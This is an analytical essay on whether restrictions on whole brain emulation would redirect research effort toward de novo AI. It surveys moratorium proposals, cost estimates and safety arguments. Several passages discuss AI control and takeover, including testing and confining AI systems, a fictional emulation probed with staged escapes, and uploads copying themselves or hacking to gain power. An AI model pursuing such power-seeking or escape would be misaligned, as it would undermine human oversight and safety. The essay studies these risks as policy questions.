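# How far restrictions on brain emulation would shift effort to de novo AI

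## Brain emulation, de novo AI and the rules in question

Whole brain emulation is the attempt to reproduce a brain's neural dynamics in software closely enough that the software behaves like the original. The target can be a particular brain or a species' brain in general. Emulation is one of the two main ways people have hoped to build machines with human-level minds. The other is de novo AI, which engineers design and train without copying any brain, today almost always using machine learning. De novo AI is far ahead and receives nearly all of the funding.

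An emulated human brain might be conscious, and if so it could suffer. Some philosophers therefore want to forbid or delay research that could create such artificial minds. Critics reply that researchers and funders would move to de novo AI, which these critics think is harder to align, that is, to build so that it does not pursue goals that conflict with human interests. The strength of this objection depends on how much effort would move, which in turn depends on what an emulation is, what rules people have proposed, and how a rule on one field could affect the other.

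### What counts as an emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) takes its distinction between simulation and emulation from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A *simulation* gives the same outputs as the target system from the same inputs and starting conditions, whatever happens inside it. An *emulation* does so by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. In the report's example, a language model trained on a person's diary may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make up something plausible, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

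Nobody yet knows how much detail a brain emulation needs. Glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones and signalling peptides may all turn out to matter. The report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, therefore lists minimum conditions for what it calls a minimal brain emulation. The model must cover approximately all neurons, follow an accurate map of the connections down to single synapses, and distinguish the various cell types. It must represent each neuron at least as a point (a unit with an electrical state but no shape), and it must run at the timescale of individual spikes. A model that meets these conditions is only a candidate, and how faithfully it matches the original is measured separately. The report and the website also differ on what counts as a "whole" brain. The report sets the threshold at 90% of the brain's neurons, and the website sets it at 95% of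 neurons across 95% of the brain's volume.

Building an emulation takes three capabilities, and researchers are at a different point with each:

- **Recording activity in the living brain.** Nobody has recorded 90% of an animal's neurons at once, cell by cell. The nearest results are about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half of the nervous system in the worm *C. elegans*.
- **Mapping structure after death, or connectomics.** Technicians fix the brain chemically, usually slice it, and image it finely enough to see synapses; software then traces the neurons and people correct the tracing. Complete maps exist for the worm (about 300 neurons) and the adult fruit fly (about 140,000). In the mouse, the largest dense reconstruction is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex.
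- **Running the model.** Worm models reproduce some basic behaviours, and whole-brain fly models predict neural responses involved in feeding and grooming. At human scale there are only feasibility tests on supercomputers.

A rule could restrict only the third step. The first two, recording and mapping, are ordinary neuroscience with medical uses, and a slice of preserved tissue cannot suffer.

To build de novo AI, a developer chooses an architecture and runs an optimisation procedure that adjusts its parameters until the outputs score well on the training data. Nobody measures a brain. Neuromorphic AI lies between brain emulation and de novo AI because it borrows principles or algorithms from the brain without copying any brain in detail. (Engineers also use "neuromorphic" for computer hardware that imitates spiking neurons.) *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad,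 2025) lists neuromorphic systems among the brain-based designs that might arrive even if fine-grained emulations do not arrive soon.

Brain emulation and de novo AI overlap. Emulation researchers already use machine learning to trace neurons, and they have to infer parameters where they lack recordings. Bradley and Saad imagine a system called Emma, which a company assembles from the averaged scans of thousands of volunteers and then tunes by trial and error for millions of subjective years. Because Emma is partly a copy and partly a product of training, anyone drafting a rule would have to decide whether to classify it as an emulation or as de novo AI.

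### The proposed rules

From here on, an *emulation rule* means any ban, moratorium, licence or funding condition that restricts emulation research but leaves machine learning largely unrestricted. Neither of the two most relevant proposals singles out emulation in its text.

The better known, from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's *Artificial Suffering* (2021), is a proposed global moratorium until 2050 on all research that "directly aims at or knowingly risks the emergence of artificial consciousness". Metzinger argues that nobody should risk a large increase in the world's suffering without very good reasons. Conscious machines could exist in enormous numbers, he says, so the increase could be dramatic and irrevocable, and nobody can calculate the risk because there is no good theory of consciousness, or of suffering in anything but animals. Better knowledge could justify repealing the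 ban before 2050 or extending it. Metzinger pairs the ban with a duty to fund research on artificial suffering, so some of the people and money displaced by a moratorium might go there instead of to AI development.

Metzinger had earlier made a broader demand. *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter* recommended that the EU ban all research on its territory that "risks or directly aims at" artificial consciousness, and seek international agreements to the same end. That version did not include the word "knowingly", so a laboratory could have broken the rule by accident. A footnote extends the ban to work that combines neuroscience and AI to develop machine consciousness. Metzinger already worried about displacement, but between countries, with strict safety standards in one place pushing AI research to places with lax ones.

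The idea made little progress in Brussels. Metzinger, one member of the European Commission's expert group on AI from 2018 to 2020, reports that the group deliberately cut the risk of artificial suffering from its final documents. He attributes this mainly to industry lobbyists, who he says saw any serious treatment of longer-term risks as bad for their marketing.

Developers who align a capable system may deceive it about whether it is being tested, erase its memory, confine it and rewrite its goals. Bradley and Saad argue that doing this to a being with moral interests would be gravely wrong. They first suggest a global moratorium on deep learning and emulation systems more advanced than current frontier models, until somebody has a plan for both aligning such systems and treating them decently. The moratorium would cover machine learning too, so it is not specific to emulation, and they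 concede that it may be unrealistic.

Bradley and Saad also tentatively propose four milder policies: prohibitions on certain architectures, funding for research on AI safety and AI consciousness, taxes, and legal protections for systems that merit moral consideration. The prohibitions could target indicators of consciousness, dangerous capabilities, or only systems that have both. A prohibition based on consciousness could cover emulations but not most machine learning, while one based on capability would not affect emulation for years. The tax would depend on the extent to which a system shows markers of moral status, multiplied by the extent of the mistreatment it would undergo if it had that status. An emulated human would score near the top on the first measure.

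### Why a general rule might bind emulation first

Metzinger's moratorium covers any artificial consciousness, whether it arises in a copied brain or in a trained network. In practice it would probably affect emulation first.

The evidence that a brain is conscious also applies to an emulation of it. Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to give an emulated human at least a 50% chance of being conscious and having moral interests. For the successors of today's deep learning systems, they claim only that some have a chance too large to ignore, and they grant that an alien psychology makes it harder to be confident. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) go further in *The Rights Monster*, arguing that current artificial neural networks are unlikely to be conscious because of their architecture. They recommend "qualiaphobic" networks, which are designed to have minimal capacity for consciousness. A regulator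 who accepted this argument would have a principled reason to exempt most of machine learning.

Developers of de novo AI can also avoid the rules by redesigning their systems. Metzinger gives four necessary conditions for suffering: the system is conscious, it has a conscious model of itself, that model includes states the system wants to end, and the system cannot recognise the model as a model. A machine learning company could try to rule out suffering by building a system that lacks one of these, or claim to have done so. Emulation researchers cannot do this, because software without the original brain's self-model is no longer an emulation of that brain. Bradley and Saad similarly argue that switching off an emulation's pain centre would probably damage the rest of its mind.

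The two fields also differ politically. Bradley and Saad observe that nobody yet has an incentive to discount emulations' interests, because useful emulations are not imminent. Machine learning has customers, investors and lobbyists, while Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation.

The word "knowingly" could also bring frontier AI under the moratorium. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic describes the moral status of its own model as "deeply uncertain". It also cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. A company that publishes such doubts will find it hard to plead ignorance, and a court that read the moratorium literally might apply it to frontier AI.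 The rule would then slow AI generally, and there would be little reason to worry about displaced effort. So "emulation first" is a guess about how the rule would be drafted and enforced, though a fairly good one.

### The law in late 2026

As of early November 2026, no jurisdiction is known to restrict brain emulation research specifically. The laboratory work falls under the same rules on animal experiments and human tissue as all other neuroscience. In April 2026, after researchers demonstrated a software recreation of a fruit fly's connectome that mimicked the fly's behaviour, the Observer Research Foundation (2026) was still urging policymakers to prepare tools for governing such work. The evidence is best for the United States, and a restriction in another country's grant terms would be easy to miss. Several American laws and bills are similar enough to a restriction on emulation research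 to be mistaken for one.

At least nine US state legislatures have introduced bills that deny AI systems consciousness, legal personhood or moral status, and Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have enacted theirs. None of these measures restricts research funding, according to The Regulatory Review, and if anything they reject the premise an emulation rule would rest on. But a rule can shrink research without forbidding it. In 1996 the US Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control from spending money to promote gun control. Funding for research on gun violence fell by 96% and stayed low for 24 years, although Congress had not banned the research. This is one precedent from an unusually bitter field, but it is a reason to count mild funding conditions as possible emulation rules.

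Other laws concern the brain data of living people. Cooley (2026), a law firm, counted nine bills on neural data across six states in the first six weeks of 2026. The Vermont Legislature (2026) has enacted a chapter on neurological rights, which include the privacy of neural data and protection from unauthorised manipulation of brain activity. Laws like these might oblige an emulation project to get consent before recording human volunteers, but they do not stop anyone from building the model.

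Tennessee's SB 1493 is the bill whose wording comes nearest to human emulation, but it targets chatbots and would mainly affect machine learning. Introduced in December 2025, it would make it a felony to knowingly train AI to "simulate a human being, including in appearance, voice, or other mannerisms". National Law Review's *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (2026) points out that this describes the basic design of every mainstream conversational system.

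A federal bill, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would do nearly the opposite of an emulation rule. It would ban AI systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and pause advanced AI development until a new regulator is operating. Because the ban is based on capability, it would not cover an emulated fly, and it would cover an emulated human only if courts counted the emulation as an AI system. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reported that the bill was still in committee in early November. Bradley and Saad's story of Emma begins with a similar law. Governments cap the size of AI models after a series of catastrophes, and decades later emulation is the most promising way around the cap.

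### Three routes from a rule to de novo AI

Critics of emulation rules usually have *redirected effort* in mind, which is the money, staff or computing power that would leave emulation because of a rule and go into advancing de novo AI. A neuroscientist who moved to epilepsy research, or a donor who switched to malaria, would not count. Because redirected effort adds to work on AI, it can shorten the time to advanced AI or leave it unchanged, but not lengthen it.

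A *lost research spillover* works against that, because emulation research may produce knowledge that helps people build de novo or neuromorphic AI. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, describes emulations as a scientific tool for studying nature's computational solutions so that people can use them elsewhere. If some of those solutions would have improved machine learning, a rule that prevents their discovery slows AI down. At present, AI seems to help emulation research more than the reverse. AI-driven tracing and faster microscopes have cut the cost of mapping a neuron from an estimated $16,500 in the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish work.

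The *lost option* is the chance, removed by the rule, that emulation would have been available as an alternative to de novo AI. Schons took up emulation because he hoped that AI that drew its thought and behaviour directly from human brains would act more in line with human values. He is less certain now, given the pace of AI development, and he expects the first running emulation of a human brain within decades, not years. The option has value only if emulation would arrive in time, people would then choose it, and it is safer than de novo AI. The last condition is open to dispute. In Emma's fictional world, a safety community warns that unaligned emulations could threaten humanity's survival.

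A rough formula keeps the three apart. Let ΔR be the change in misalignment risk, the chance that advanced AI pursues goals that conflict with human interests, with catastrophic results. Then

ΔR ≈ r × (m₁ − m₂) + p × b

Here m₁ is the number of months by which redirected effort brings forward AGI (AI that matches people across most cognitive work), and m₂ is the number of months by which lost spillovers delay it. The factor r is the extra risk from each month of earlier arrival. The last term represents the lost option, where p is the amount by which the rule lowers the chance that emulation is ready and chosen in place of de novo AI, and b is the risk that this choice would have avoided. If emulations are the more dangerous technology, b is negative. The formula leaves out the possibility that a lost spillover might have been knowledge useful for alignment.

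The terms can have opposite signs, so a rule could speed AI up and still lower the total risk, or slow AI down and raise it. Each term therefore needs a separate estimate, based on different evidence: budgets and careers for m₁, the record of brain research in machine learning for m₂, and forecasts of emulation compared with forecasts of AGI for p.

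## The case that emulation rules would strengthen de novo AI

At its strongest, the argument against emulation rules has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Emulation and de novo AI are rival routes to the same goal, machines with human-level intelligence.
2. A rule that restricts one route raises the relative return on the other, so some of the blocked effort moves there.
3. Human-level emulations would be safer than human-level de novo AI.
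4. An emulation rule therefore raises misalignment risk.

### Who holds the premises

Eth's *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) treats emulation, neuromorphic AI and de novo AI as the three main paths to AGI. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) summarises a workshop near Oxford where Jacob Cannell argued that uploads (emulations of particular people) will be used as workers only if they cost no more than AGI. Cannell also named personal survival as a motive for uploading. De novo AI is no substitute for emulation for people with that motive, or for neuroscientists who want to know how a real cortex works. The first premise, that de novo AI can substitute for emulation, therefore holds for only some people in the field.

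Direct defences of the second premise are hard to find. Eth comes close when he says that the less someone trusts de novo AI, the more they should support neuroscience instead. In Bradley and Saad's story of Emma, a cap on AI models makes emulation attractive, which is substitution in the opposite direction. Supporters of emulation also argue that emulated workers could do much of what AI does, which would leave investors less reason to pay for AI. If so, a ban on emulation would protect AI from a competitor. But a competitor affects investment only once investors expect it to arrive, and it is hard to believe that anyone is investing less in machine learning today because they expect emulated office workers.

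The second premise also concerns only the *relative* return. A rule makes emulation a worse prospect but does not raise the return on de novo AI. Displaced researchers would compare all their remaining options, including ordinary neuroscience, and how many chose AI would depend on their skills and on who was hiring.

AI safety researchers are interested in emulation because of premise 3. Foresight Institute describes emulation as a possible source of software intelligence that is aligned with humans simply because it comes from human brains. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon calls emulations "a relatively known quantity compared to AIs".

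None of these people infers that restricting emulation is harmful from the claim that emulation is worth promoting. Eth recommends speeding emulation up and does not discuss banning it. Salamon concludes only that acceleration is worth investigating, and she is least certain about whether anyone could make emulation come first. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, expresses doubt that accelerating the technology would be good overall.

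The inference from "more emulation research would be good" to "less would be bad" holds only if the rule removes the same research that supporters want to add. Eth wants more work on nanoscale probes that could record activity inside living brain tissue, because he thinks emulation needs them and neuromorphic AI probably does not. He favours faster emulation only if it does not make neuromorphic AI, which he considers the most dangerous of the three, more likely to arrive first. A rule that stopped all detailed brain modelling might remove research he fears along with research he wants. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts premise 3 but rejects the conclusion. It argues that finished emulations would probably be well worth their risks, but that AI developers would exploit the partial understanding of the brain that researchers gain on the way.

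Eth, writing about AI and neuroscience, gives general reasons against trying to slow a risky technology. Researchers may dismiss all safety concerns as alarmism, the most careful people may leave the field to the least careful, and in the worst case the work continues in secret. If a rule on emulation had these effects, the result would be more reckless emulation research, which is a different harm from more de novo AI.

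### Which claim needs which premise

The conclusion combines a claim about timelines with two separate claims about risk.

| Claim | What has to be true | What makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| The rule brings AGI forward | Blocked effort moves to de novo AI and speeds it up | Whether emulations are safer |
| Risk rises because AGI comes sooner | The same, and earlier arrival is more dangerous | Whether emulations are safer |
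| Risk rises because an alternative is gone | Emulations are safer, and would have been ready and chosen | Whether any effort moves |

The claim about timelines does not depend on premise 1, because an engineer who trains networks to trace neurons could take a job at an AI company whether or not emulation was a route to AGI. Premise 3 matters only to the claim about a lost alternative, which could be true even if no displaced researcher moved to AI work. In the formula for ΔR, premise 3 determines the sign of b, the risk that people would avoid by choosing emulation.

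### Eth's comparison of the three routes

Eth ranks the safety of the routes by two opposing effects. The more an AI resembles a brain, the messier its design and the harder it is to choose its values, which steadily lowers safety. But an AI that copies one person's brain very closely also inherits that person's values, such as compassion, which raises safety sharply towards that end of the range. Together the effects produce a J-shaped curve, on which neuromorphic AI is the least safe, de novo AI is in between and emulation is the safest. Eth based the curve on judgement, not data, and took the low ranking of neuromorphic AI from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

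The curve is less favorable to the emulations that might come first. Eth places a simulation of a *generic* human brain somewhere between neuromorphic AI and emulation, where the curve is rising out of the dip. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a memo on the discussion forum LessWrong, interprets Maximilian Schons's forecast as describing an aggregate brain of this kind, not a copy of a particular person. Emma, whose makers averaged thousands of scans, is another example. A brain averaged from many people does not inherit any one person's character.

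Eth thinks emulations' inherited values would spare developers two hard problems. To align de novo AI, developers would have to learn how to give a system any chosen values at all, and then how to specify values such as fairness or happiness. Eth wrote this before large language models, which acquire a usable notion of fairness from human text. The harder problem now is to be sure that a system acts on that notion. Emulation still has some advantage here, because a faithful copy has the original person's motives as well as their concepts. Psychologists and psychiatrists could also use what they already know about people to screen emulations for antisocial tendencies.

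Eth further expects small copying errors to be tolerable, because brains withstand small disturbances. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* suggests that this is true of the rules by which a neuron responds to its inputs from moment to moment, since patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can still think and speak. The rules of plasticity, by which synapses change over hours and days, seem much more sensitive. SSRI antidepressants alter emotional processing, benzodiazepines impair the formation of memories, and a difference of one amino acid in an enzyme called COMT measurably affects a person's cognitive style. On this view, an emulation with slightly wrong plasticity rules would probably resemble a person on long-term medication, who is recognisably the same but learns, regulates emotion and behaves somewhat differently.

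Such errors would be hard to catch. Imaging a whole brain finely enough to resolve its synapses destroys the tissue, so researchers cannot scan the same brain twice to see what changed. An emulation might pass a psychiatric interview on its first day and drift afterwards.

### Copying and editing

Eth argues that one unsafe emulation would be less of an emergency than one unsafe de novo AI, because the world already has billions of human-level minds and none of them has taken it over. But this comparison leaves out copying. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that a single upload on fast hardware could become a vast population of very fast thinkers, and humanity would be unlikely to keep up. Salamon adds that copies of one mind should coordinate more easily than people do, and could gain power economically or by hacking.

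How soon this becomes a danger depends on hardware. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that one emulation running at human speed would need the computing capacity of 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If so, the first emulations would be few and no faster than people, and their developers could watch them closely. These emulations would also do much less useful work than many fast ones would.

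Eth expects emulations to improve themselves slowly because the brain's design is tangled, and he thinks this would leave humanity time to stop a dangerous one. Salamon agrees that the brain looks like "spaghetti code", but argues that people could improve it the way evolution did, by trying variations. Once they found a version that worked, they could copy it to every available machine.

A person's values would be most at risk during this kind of trial and error. Suppose a laboratory makes thousands of altered copies of an emulation and keeps the ones that do best on reasoning tests. The tests do not measure kindness, so this selection would not preserve it. Most alterations would do damage, so the emulations that agreed to run this process on copies of themselves would be those least troubled by creating damaged minds, and they might not be the most careful people to oversee it. Longer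 pauses between rounds would give the improved minds time to notice their values shifting, but everyone with the technology would have to accept the delay.

Eth answers that emulations would avoid changes that would turn them into people they disapprove of. That is plausible for emulations that control their own editing, but an emulation on a company's servers might have no say in how it is edited. Salamon warns that edited brains "can become inhuman fast". She also cites an essay by Bostrom about a competitive world in which engineers develop job skills separately from the human traits that normally go with them.

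### Two transitions instead of one

Bostrom prefers that de novo AI come first mainly because developing emulation first would not remove the need to face de novo AI later. The human brain limits what an emulation can become, and de novo AI has no such limit, so somebody will probably build it anyway. Humanity would then go through two dangerous transitions.

A little algebra shows what Eth has to establish in reply. Let d be the risk of catastrophe if people build de novo AI without help, e the risk from the arrival of emulations, and d′ the risk from de novo AI if emulations help to build it. Taking the emulation route first is safer when

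e + (1 − e) × d′ < d

If d is 20% and e is 5%, both made-up values, d′ has to be below about 15.8%, so the emulations would have to cut the risk of the second transition by about a fifth to make up for the risk of the first. The b in the earlier formula is the difference between the two sides, d − e − (1 − e) × d′.

Eth agrees that the second transition would be more dangerous, and his case depends mainly on a low d′. He expects the public to care a lot about who is uploaded first, and to favour people who are both able and ethical. He also draws on *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson's forecast of an economy run by emulations. Hanson expects most emulations to be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people today. On weaker evidence, he also expects them to be more law-abiding and better coordinated. Fast emulations could also provide far more of the human feedback from which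 AI systems learn values.

Hanson's emulations have these traits because employers select and train profitable workers. Eth concedes that a preference for ethical candidates might not last in such a market, and that fiercer competition could make the race to de novo AI closer and lead firms to treat safeguards as a luxury. This creates some tension in the argument, because the market that makes emulations capable researchers may also force them to hurry.

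Salamon argues that emulations could give a leading project more time to work on safety. The United States was about four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. If a project with a similar lead had emulations running at a thousand times human speed, they would have four thousand subjective years to design safety measures. Faster computers would speed up emulated overseers along with the AI they were watching. But her example assumes a great deal of spare hardware, which the estimate of 10,000 or more chips for a single real-time emulation makes doubtful. Emulated researchers could also design AGI faster, which would help projects that neglected safety. The extra time is useful only if the leading project spends it on safety and keeps its rivals from catching up.

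Other supporters hope, more modestly, that emulated people would be cheap supervisors. A developer could have a human-like mind check many more of an AI system's decisions than biological staff could manage. Police forces would already have experience with criminals who run on computers, and might therefore guard large data centres more closely. But the economy would probably grow much faster in a world with many digital workers. Total investment in AI could then be larger even if investors put a smaller share of their money into it, and the rapid social change might leave governments less able to deal with AI.

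Some advocates call emulation a hedge. They argue that scientists who build an AI they believe is safe, test it as well as they can and connect it to the internet may not get a second chance if they are wrong. If scientists instead uploaded a thousand engineers, psychologists, philosophers and businesspeople, and a few turned out to be sociopaths, the others could restrain them. These advocates also think the public would understand the danger of a power-hungry upload more easily than that of a misaligned AI.

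The hedge depends on keeping the thousand minds different and roughly equal in power. If one gains a hundred times as much hardware as the rest, or fills the system with copies of itself, the majority can no longer restrain it. Some who favour the hedge also admit that a malicious upload might cause more suffering than an indifferent AI, because sadism is a human trait.

### davidad's uploading proposal

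The most detailed plan for using emulations in this way came from David Dalrymple, a researcher better known online as davidad. He presented it at the 2023 workshop, saying it might produce human uploads before 2040 with unlimited funding. Later that year he discussed it in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* with Anders Sandberg, the AI safety researcher Lisa Thiergart and a host who writes as jacobjacob. The host said its appeal was that most plans for a good outcome require either slower AI progress or more productive alignment researchers, whereas uploading would let the same researchers work faster.

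Technicians would slice a preserved human brain and expand the tissue elevenfold in each dimension, so that synapses would be visible under light microscopes. They would tag the proteins in the neurons' membranes with fluorescent markers, because Dalrymple doubts that shape alone reveals how a synapse behaves. Meanwhile, other researchers would record activity in organoids (small pieces of lab-grown human neural tissue), scan them, and train a model to predict the activity from the structure. The model would then be used to turn the whole-brain scan into a running emulation.

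Dalrymple estimated the cost during the dialogue. The swollen brain would fill about 1.9 cubic metres. To image it in ten years, the project would need about 600,000 microscopes at $200,000 each, or $120 billion before research and running costs. If the shape of a synapse turned out to predict its proteins after all, X-ray imaging at 300 synchrotron beamlines might image the brain for $3 billion.

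The host also asked whether a company could take a shortcut by training a very large AI model to predict neural activity the way language models predict words. Thiergart feared that such a model might reproduce the recorded activity through different mechanisms than the brain's and behave unpredictably in new situations. Dalrymple largely agreed. The safety argument for emulation therefore applies only to systems that copy the brain's causal structure, and a neural network that imitates brain recordings would be de novo AI with unusual training data.

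Readers raised the more basic problem that an upload without working plasticity could not learn. One suggested that a mathematics olympiad medallist, uploaded at the door of the exam room, might still solve the problems. But research takes weeks and months, during which people learn new things and build on them. Another reader replied that a frozen copy of the physicist Edward Witten would know far more string theory than GPT-4 but could not write groundbreaking papers as the real Witten could. In a reply that is evidently his, Dalrymple agreed that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. They might still be useful if researchers could divide hard problems into pieces small enough for short-lived workers, but he was very unsure of that. He added that uploading would not save the world even with plasticity solved, which was partly why he was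 no longer pursuing it.

This creates a dilemma for premise 3. If developers leave plasticity out, the emulation's values should stay the same, but it can do little of the research that would reduce d′. Adding plasticity lets it do that research, but errors in the plasticity rules may change its character while it works. Developers would have to get those rules very nearly right for an emulation to be both useful and trustworthy over several years.

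The commenters also disagreed about who would volunteer. The scan kills the original, so one expected unusual people and possibly "a dangerous fanatic". Others pointed to astronauts, to climbers who attempted mountains that had killed everyone before them, and to people who were already dying. So there would probably be volunteers, but the project would need people who were also good at alignment research and had trustworthy values, a much smaller group.

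They disagreed most sharply about what a hundred years of extra research would achieve. One commenter thought it would be enough for ordinary alignment researchers to solve the problem, if a solution exists. Another expected them to settle on a plausible-sounding answer that did not work and kill everyone by relying on it. The crux is whether alignment research lacks time or a way to recognise a correct answer. Faster copies of today's researchers would help with a lack of time, but they would have the same blind spots as the originals. Even a correct answer would reduce the risk only if AI developers adopted it.

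### Emulations would need aligning too

80,000 Hours doubts that a person's motives would stay the same in a digital environment very different from the one their brain evolved for, and notes that people can already be selfish and cruel. In Bradley and Saad's story, humanity's mostly good record of raising human brains reassures the public. Emma's makers still stage false escapes to see what she will do, and they adjust her until she avoids reflecting on her values. Then they prepare special editions of her for militaries and totalitarian regimes. The story is fiction, not a forecast, but it reasonably suggests that the values an emulation starts with may matter less than the wishes of whoever owns the hardware.

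The safety argument also conflicts with the reason for having an emulation rule. Many of the advantages Salamon lists come from control. Developers could restart an emulation from a saved state, test it repeatedly, and confine it to a narrow role in a larger system. Bradley and Saad condemn this kind of treatment, and Salamon accepts that moral objections might prevent it.

A government that had seriously considered banning emulation because of the suffering involved would probably restrict these methods even if it allowed the research to continue. Critics of a ban should therefore estimate b assuming that most of these methods are unavailable. The emulations would then be a small number of faithful, unedited copies of well-chosen people, with something close to ordinary human rights. Such copies would probably be safer than de novo AI of the same ability, so b is more likely positive than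 negative. But they would be slower, more expensive and harder to direct than the tireless emulated researchers that the larger estimates of the benefit depend on.

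## The case that the effect is too small to matter

Restrictions on emulation would push effort into de novo AI only if someone treats the two as substitutes, and perhaps hardly anyone does. Companies that want cognitive work would not buy it from emulations at any foreseeable price, and many supporters of emulation want things that AI cannot provide. On this view m₁, the number of months by which redirected effort brings AGI forward, is close to zero.

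The fullest case comes from *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the LessWrong memo by djbinder cited earlier on plasticity and chip counts. LessWrong's index of posts on emulation dates it to 28 April 2026. djbinder concludes that donors probably should not fund emulation research to make AI safer. The memo argues that emulation would most likely arrive after AGI, and that the knowledge gained from an extra $100 million of research would speed AI up by about a day. It does not discuss banning emulation, but if adding $100 million to the field would change little, removing a similar sum should change little too.

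djbinder wrote the memo with Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic. The ideas are djbinder's, but Claude wrote most of the appendices, including the derivation of what an emulation would cost to run. The numbers are therefore rough estimates, and at least one step looks wrong.

### What an emulation would cost to run

djbinder starts from a moderately detailed model in the report by Zanichelli and colleagues. It has 86 billion neurons, each split into five electrical compartments, and 170 trillion synapses. The computer updates everything 10,000 times per second of brain time. This takes about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s (basic calculations per second), nearly all of it for the synapses:

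synapses: 1.7 × 10^14 × 80,000 FLOP/s ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

neurons: 8.6 × 10^10 × 3.45 × 10^6 FLOP/s ≈ 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s

An Nvidia H100 performs about 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s on this kind of work, so the calculation alone needs about 209,000 chips. (The H100 has circuits that do the dense matrix multiplication used in machine learning much faster, but a brain model cannot use them.) The chips also have to fetch every synapse from memory 10,000 times a second, which takes longer than the arithmetic and raises the total to between 400,000 and a million chips. This model also lacks long-term plasticity, so it cannot form lasting memories. Adding it would roughly double both the calculation and the data.

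Most of these updates are unnecessary. Cortical neurons fire only one to five times a second, so more than 99.9% of the time a synapse has no new signal to process. An *event-driven* simulation updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Between spikes the synapse's state decays along a known exponential curve, so the program can calculate its current value in about 100 operations. At one spike a second, the computation per synapse falls from 80,000 operations a second to 100.

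The whole simulation speeds up by much less, 10 to 50 times on djbinder's estimate. Graphics chips are slow at fetching synapses scattered across memory, and the neurons still need an update at every step. Tens of thousands of chips would also have to exchange spikes, and nobody has published a benchmark at that scale. Storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 roughly doubles the speed again, but the appendix appears to count this gain twice, once as fewer operations and once as faster chips. Without the double counting, the central case needs nearly 10,000 chips for the calculation, not 5,000.

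The error does not change the total, because memory is now the tighter limit. The machine has to keep every synapse's state in memory, however rarely the synapse is active. With plasticity included, the synapses take up about 3.5 petabytes (3.5 million gigabytes), and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes. The main way to shrink the data further is to delete the weakest synapses, assuming the brain does not need them.

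| Event-driven model | Synapse data | H100-equivalents | Cost per hour at $2 per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every synapse | 3.5 petabytes | about 40,000 | $80,000 |
| Delete some | 2 petabytes | about 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Delete most | 1 petabyte | about 10,000 | $20,000 |

Nobody has validated this kind of pruning in a detailed brain model, so the two cheaper cases are optimistic. Costs could also exceed those in the top row. If the variables that govern plasticity need 32-bit precision, the data grow to about 4.5 petabytes and the machine to about 56,000 chips. Chips with more memory would reduce the number needed, but only until computation became the limit again.

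Existing simulations are a long way from this. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, as Maximilian Schons recounts in Asimov Press. They had to guess at much of the wiring and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. Even with these simplifications, the model ran 120 times slower than real time.

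Extra chips would not make an emulation much faster than a person, because all of them must finish one step before any can start the next. On a 20,000-chip machine, computing the neurons alone takes about 11 microseconds per step. That is too slow for ten times human speed, which requires steps of 10 microseconds, though five times human speed allows 20. At a hundred times human speed, each step would have to take one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return. Salamon's emulated researchers, who think a thousand times faster than people, would need a different kind of computer.

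### Who would buy one

At $40,000 an hour and one to five times human speed, an emulation provides an hour of human thought for $8,000 to $40,000. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, so the emulation costs 40 to 200 times as much as the person it copies, even before comparing it with AI.

AI is far cheaper than emulation. At the prices djbinder uses, a frontier model writes a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while an emulation would need several hours at $40,000 an hour, or about a million times as much. The two memos might differ in quality, so it is better to compare what the same hardware could run. The 20,000 chips that run one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a current frontier model, or about 200 copies of a much larger future one. An emulated expert would have to be worth hundreds or thousands of AI workers to justify using those chips.

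If a government now banned emulation, emulated labour would go from extremely expensive to unavailable, and customers already buying AI would carry on as before. Investors in AI would gain no business from the ban, so it would give them no reason to spend more.

Robin Hanson's forecasts support the opposite view because they assume cheap computing. In his model, as LessWrong's page on emulation summarises it, an uploaded mind keeps making copies of itself to do work until a copy earns only what it costs to run. At a running cost of $40,000 an hour, the mind would stop before making its first copy.

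Hardware will probably get cheaper before anyone can emulate a human brain. If the price of computing halved every three years, the cost of an emulation would fall to today's professional wages after 16 to 23 years. This weakens djbinder's comparison with human workers, which uses current prices for a product that may be decades away. The comparison with AI is less affected, because AI runs on the same chips and would get cheaper too.

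Some buyers might still want an emulation of a particular person and not just good work. For example, a founder might hope to keep running a company after death. A ban would do little to move these buyers to AI. At most, some might settle for a language model trained on the person's letters and emails.

### What people want from emulation

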